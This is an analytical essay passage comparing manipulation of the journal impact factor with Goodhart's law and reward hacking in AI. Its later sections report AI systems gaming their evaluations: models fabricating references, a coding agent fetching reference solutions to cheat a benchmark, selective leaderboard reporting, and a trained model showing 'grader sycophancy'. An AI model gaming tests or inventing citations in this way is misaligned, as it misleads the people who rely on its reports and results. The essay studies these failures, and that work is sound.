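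Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies sells data services to publishers, objected that the classifier is known to flag genuine papers. Barnett accepted that some of the 4,085 may be real research, but argued that in such a large sample this would not change the overall pattern. His argument holds if the mistakes are random, because genuine papers among the fakes would then make the two groups look more alike, and the true gap would be larger than the team measured.

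A large sample does not correct systematic mistakes. The classifier uses titles and abstracts, so it may flag honest papers on fashionable, formulaic topics. Such papers could well attract quick citations and cite one another without fraud.

The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reported that the suspect papers drew 50% to 100% more citations than the others but had fewer readers. A fashionable topic ought to bring more readers as well, so it is less likely to explain all of the extra citations.

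Two other studies did not use the classifier. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* checked the genetic sequences that authors said they had used. It found 91 papers in *Molecular Cancer* with wrongly identified sequences, and other authors had cited those papers 7,932 times. A wrong sequence can be an honest mistake, but the finding confirms that unreliable papers in a prominent journal can be heavily cited.

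*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) followed about 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. Journals retracted 0.035% of those that cited no retracted paper, 0.27% of those that cited one and 0.51% of those that cited two. Some journals retract far more than others, but even among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were about three times as high for those that cited retracted work. This is consistent with paper mills citing their own products, though careless authors who cite bad work would produce a similar pattern.

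### Taking out retracted papers

Clarivate ignores citations to and from retracted papers, which deals with part of this problem. Suppose the invented journal retracts ten papers that had eight citations each. Its JIF falls from 2.0 to 320 ÷ 200, or 1.6. The retracted papers still count in the denominator, which lowers the score slightly more. Without them, it would be about 1.7.

The change has had little effect so far. Clarivate told Retraction Watch that it affected 1% of journals in its first year, and Quaderi put retracted items at 0.04% of Web of Science. She also told Zhang that citations have become a kind of currency and that a high count no longer implies high quality. She thinks the best way to fight paper mills is to change how institutions evaluate research.

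Clarivate also considers only retractions on record by 31 December of the year whose citations it is counting. A fake paper published in 2025 can raise other journals' 2025 JIFs by citing their recent work, and Clarivate will disregard those citations only if the journal that published the paper retracts it by the end of that year.

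## How the example is used in debates about AI, and how well it fits

Writers on AI often cite Goodhart's law but seldom mention the journal impact factor (JIF). LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the risks of AI, explains the law with a story about a Soviet factory that made large numbers of tiny shoes because officials graded it on how many it produced. An example on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, is closer to the JIF. In it, a university promotes researchers for the number of papers they publish, so they publish flawed work or split one paper into three. But a count of papers is a different proxy from the JIF, and Clarivate's remedies would not stop researchers from inflating it.

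Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that AI makes Goodhart's law more pressing because training a model consists of improving a number. Their examples come from outside academic publishing and include English hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances to meet a target, American teachers who altered test scores, and YouTube, which treated watch time as a sign that viewers were happy. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, does use academic examples, such as citation counts, papers in top-tier journals and the h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each).

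John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) mention the impact factor only in passing in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. In one place they put it beside the objective function of an AI system, the number that training tries to improve. Both are single scores that people built to rank options.

In *Proxy failure in academia*, a commentary on their article, Watve (2024) argues that journals and authors both gain from manipulating citations, and that universities and funders tolerate this because a number saves them from reading the research. In another commentary, Jakob Kapeller and colleagues point out that even the publication of their own piece depends on the JIF formula. If Web of Science classed such short pieces as full articles, each would add to the denominator, so printing them would lower the journal's JIF.

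John and colleagues also give a general argument for the comparison. They think a proxy comes under pressure when its value has consequences for someone and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. The JIF meets both conditions, since careers depend on it and a single editorial can raise it by a point. They add that a proxy under pressure does not necessarily fail.

### Four kinds of failure

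In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can fail. They call whoever acts on the proxy the "regulator".

Regressional failure can happen without misconduct. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also favours luck. Suppose the journals in a field have an average JIF of 2.0, and half of the variation between them is noise. The best estimate of the score a journal deserves is then 3.0 if its JIF is 4.0. The JIF does fail in this way, but so does every imperfect measure.

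Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary journals in one field, those with higher JIFs may well publish better papers. But the journals with the highest JIFs include some that print only reviews, and their scores reflect how researchers cite reviews. The example fits extremal failure only loosely, because review journals score highly by their nature and not because anyone pushed their scores up.

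In causal failure, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A university that pays its staff to publish in journals with high JIFs risks this. Staff may send the same work to journals with higher JIFs, which would raise the university's average JIF without changing its research.

Adversarial failure involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The regulator's incentive gives the other person a new reason to raise the measure, in addition to their existing aims, and they find a way the regulator had overlooked. Coercive citation and citation cartels fit this description closely. Paper mills fit less well, because any boost to a journal's JIF may be a by-product of their business.

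Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on who counts as the regulator. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes grades, the failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator and adversarial if the teacher answers to someone else. The same question applies to an editor who cites all of the journal's recent papers in an editorial, but it has no clear answer because the JIF has no single regulator. Clarivate calculates the score, universities reward high scores and publishers advertise them.

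Some of the JIF's best-known faults fall outside all four kinds. Even if nobody had ever tried to raise it, the JIF would mislead a committee that used it to compare a mathematician with a biochemist, or that judged one paper by its journal's average. Kapeller and colleagues make the general point that a proxy can be bad without any feedback that makes it worse. Goodhart's law is about deterioration, so anyone who uses the JIF to illustrate it needs evidence that the JIF became a worse measure.

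### Did the measure get worse?

Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, conclude that it did. They analysed data on more than 120 million papers, along with journal rankings from SCImago, which include a two-year citation average much like the JIF. That average almost doubled between 1999 and 2016. Other figures changed too:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
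| Papers per journal each year | 74.2 (1999) | 99.6 (2016) |
| Papers in top-quarter journals | 550,109 (1999) | 1,187,514 (2016) |
| Average length in pages | 14.4 (1950) | 8.4 (2014) |
| Papers that cite their authors' own work | 3.67% (1950) | 8.29% (2014) |

None of these figures measures the quality of research. Suppose every paper in the invented journal's field starts citing twice as many recent papers. Every JIF in the field doubles, including the invented journal's, which rises from 2.0 to 4.0, but the ranking doesn't change. John and colleagues call this inflation, and note that some proxies remain informative while it happens.

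Several of the other trends have innocent explanations. Fire and Guestrin count a self-citation when a paper cites another that shares an author with it, not when a journal cites itself. Author lists more than tripled in length between 1900 and 2014, and reference lists also grew, so more papers would cite their authors' earlier work even if nobody cared about the count.

They also blame the pursuit of high JIFs for the growing share of papers in top journals by people who had published there before. At *Cell*, this share rose from under 40% in 1980 to about 80% in 2016. They suggest that editors who receive too many submissions choose familiar names because they seem safer. This may be true, but longer author lists would also raise the share.

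A more direct test is how closely a journal's JIF matches the citations its papers receive. Lozano, Larivière and Gingras (2012), in *The weakening relationship between the Impact Factor and papers' citations in the digital age*, measured this for the years 1902 to 2009. The relationship strengthened for most of the twentieth century and has weakened since about 1990. They attributed the change to digital access, which lets readers find a paper without going through its journal. The decline began sooner in physics, which moved online early.

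The timing supports their explanation, because the excess of recent self-citations that Chorus and Waltman found started to grow only around 2004. Gaming may have weakened the link further after that, but it is unlikely to have started the decline. If researchers used to cite whatever their library held and now cite what a search turns up, citations may even have become a better guide to individual papers. But the weaker link still makes a journal's JIF a less reliable way to judge a paper.

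The clearest evidence of damage from gaming concerns single journals, such as *Cell Transplantation*. Neither of these large studies shows comparable damage to the JIF as a whole.

### Rewards with a second measure

AI researchers can sometimes measure this kind of damage directly. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries different actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned more reward. If the reward leaves out part of what the designers want, it is misspecified, and the system may learn to score well in ways that defeat the reward's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking.

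OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains why the company uses proxies. OpenAI wants its models to give helpful and accurate answers, but people have to check answers carefully to judge this. It therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's preferences, but warns against optimising such a proxy too much.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much is too much. They let one large reward model stand in for human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by picking the best of many answers, the gain followed this curve:

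gain in true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β, and beyond that point more optimisation makes the answers worse.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a simple measure of how far the true reward falls from its peak, f(1) − f(λ*). Here f(λ) is the true reward at optimisation pressure λ, which runs from 0 to 1, and λ* is the pressure at which the true reward peaks. If the true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the measure is −0.3. The experiments used small simulated worlds, where researchers can calculate the true reward.

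Nobody can draw such a curve for the JIF, because research quality has no trusted second measure. Oliver Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) notes that journals would ideally know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but can't find out in time. Watve adds that a business can check its managers' figures against profit, whereas the organisations that oversee science have no objective view of its progress. Retractions and failed replications expose some bad papers but can't rank the good ones. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that the outcome for science depends on how much effort verification takes, which AI could change.

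Some proxies for scholarship are already easier to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studied references that language models make up. An evaluator who only counts references will reward a fake one as much as a real one, but searching for them will usually show which is which.

Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in models trained only to predict text and 56.7% in models with further training, such as training to follow instructions or produce answers that people prefer. A scoring model that used only surface features of the references gave the further-trained models' answers the higher score 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more references.

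Naboulsi still answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not, and models that had simply learned to follow instructions might behave the same way. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to prove that it causes fabrication. Critics of the JIF can't run a comparable experiment on the world's journals. Coerced citations are also harder to check, because they refer to real papers and looking them up reveals nothing wrong.

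### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or comparisons used to score and rank AI models. It resembles the JIF more closely than a training reward does, because the companies that respond to it have products to sell. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways a benchmark can lose its value: developers train on data that includes the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to the tastes of its raters.

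Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still be expected to exceed their true level by about two standard deviations of the measurement error. Such selective reporting is a case of regressional failure, which a company can bring about on purpose.

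LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied that private testing was open to all developers and that fresh votes after a model's release would remove the effect of a lucky score. Fresh votes do correct for luck, but not for the advantage a model gets from being tuned to please voters. LMArena had revised its rules earlier that month, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released.

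Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, introduced a penalty for reward hacking in August 2026. According to Naboulsi, its index of coding agents now counts an attempt at the benchmark Terminal-Bench as zero if the company finds that the model cheated, for example by fetching the reference solution from the web. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 10 of those 60, it scores 50%. Clarivate treats retracted papers similarly. It removes their citations from the impact factor but still counts the papers in the denominator.

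Suppression is much harsher, because the journal loses its whole score. It is also a stronger deterrent, because under the Artificial Analysis rule a model loses nothing by cheating on a task it would have failed anyway. But Artificial Analysis can penalise a particular attempt for what the model did, whereas Clarivate has only citation data, which can't show whether an editor pressured an author. Clarivate is more open about the results, since it publishes figures for each suppressed journal, while Artificial Analysis doesn't publish how often it flags attempts.

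Researchers can also attack a benchmark to find its weaknesses. Naboulsi describes an audit by Zhong and colleagues, who found that 16% of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks were exploitable and then strengthened the programs that check the answers. The nearest equivalent for the JIF was the protest editorial in *Folia Phoniatrica et Logopaedica*, which caused the journal to lose its score.

### How much the differences matter

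Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a mathematical case for a shared structure. They adapt an economic model of workers whose employers can measure only part of the job and prove that an AI system with limited resources will underinvest in whatever its evaluation leaves out.

The same reasoning applies to an editor with 100 hours to divide between finding papers that will attract citations and checking papers for errors. Suppose both tasks matter equally, and the value of each grows with the square root of the time spent on it. The best split is 50 hours each, for a total value of 14.1 (√50 + √50). Now suppose half the editor's motivation comes from the JIF, which rewards only the first task. The editor will spend 80 hours finding papers and 20 checking them. The value of the first task rises from 7.1 to 8.9, but the total falls to 13.4.

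This proof compares the editor with an ideal editor. Without the JIF, a real editor might be lazy or favour friends, so the proof doesn't show that the JIF does more harm than good.

Wang and Huang think AI differs from most human incentive schemes because designers can inspect a reward model and predict which qualities a system will neglect. The journal impact factor is more like AI in this respect than most such schemes are, because its formula is public and anyone can calculate what one more review or editorial would add to a journal's score.

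They also observe that each fix for reward hacking tends to lead to new forms of it. The JIF has a similar problem, since excluding self-citations does nothing about citation cartels, and testing pairs of journals does little about paper mills. It is less clear whether blocking one form of manipulation has led editors to adopt another.

The main objection to the analogy is that editors and authors have professional norms, which probably limit the damage. Most of the researchers in Fong and Wilhite's surveys disapproved of coercive citation, even if many would go along with it. An AI system has only the norms it acquired in training, so a system without such norms may go further in exploiting its metric than editors and authors have with the JIF.

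Feedback is also much slower for journals. An editor gets a new JIF once a year, while a training process can score an AI system many thousands of times a day, which can turn up loopholes that no editor would have the patience to find. The slower cycle gives Clarivate time to respond.

A weaker objection is that editors who send coercive letters mean to game the impact factor, while AI systems have no such intent. John and colleagues point to AI research as evidence that a proxy can fail without anyone meaning to game it. The difference in intent has also become less clear. Naboulsi cites 2026 work by Qi and colleagues, who trained a model on 80 tasks they had identified as vulnerable to reward hacking. The model's reasoning included thoughts about how it was being graded and a desire to maximise its score. One such pattern, which they called grader sycophancy, appeared in 27% of episodes.

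A more important difference may be what happens to those who rely on a bad measure. John and colleagues argue that a proxy drifts less when the regulator is also under pressure, such as a company that misleading targets can bankrupt. A developer whose model does well on tests but badly in practice will hear about it from customers, but a university that promotes the wrong people because of the JIF may never find out. The JIF is therefore a closer parallel for uses of AI whose results are hard to check than for uses where failures are soon noticed, such as much of coding.
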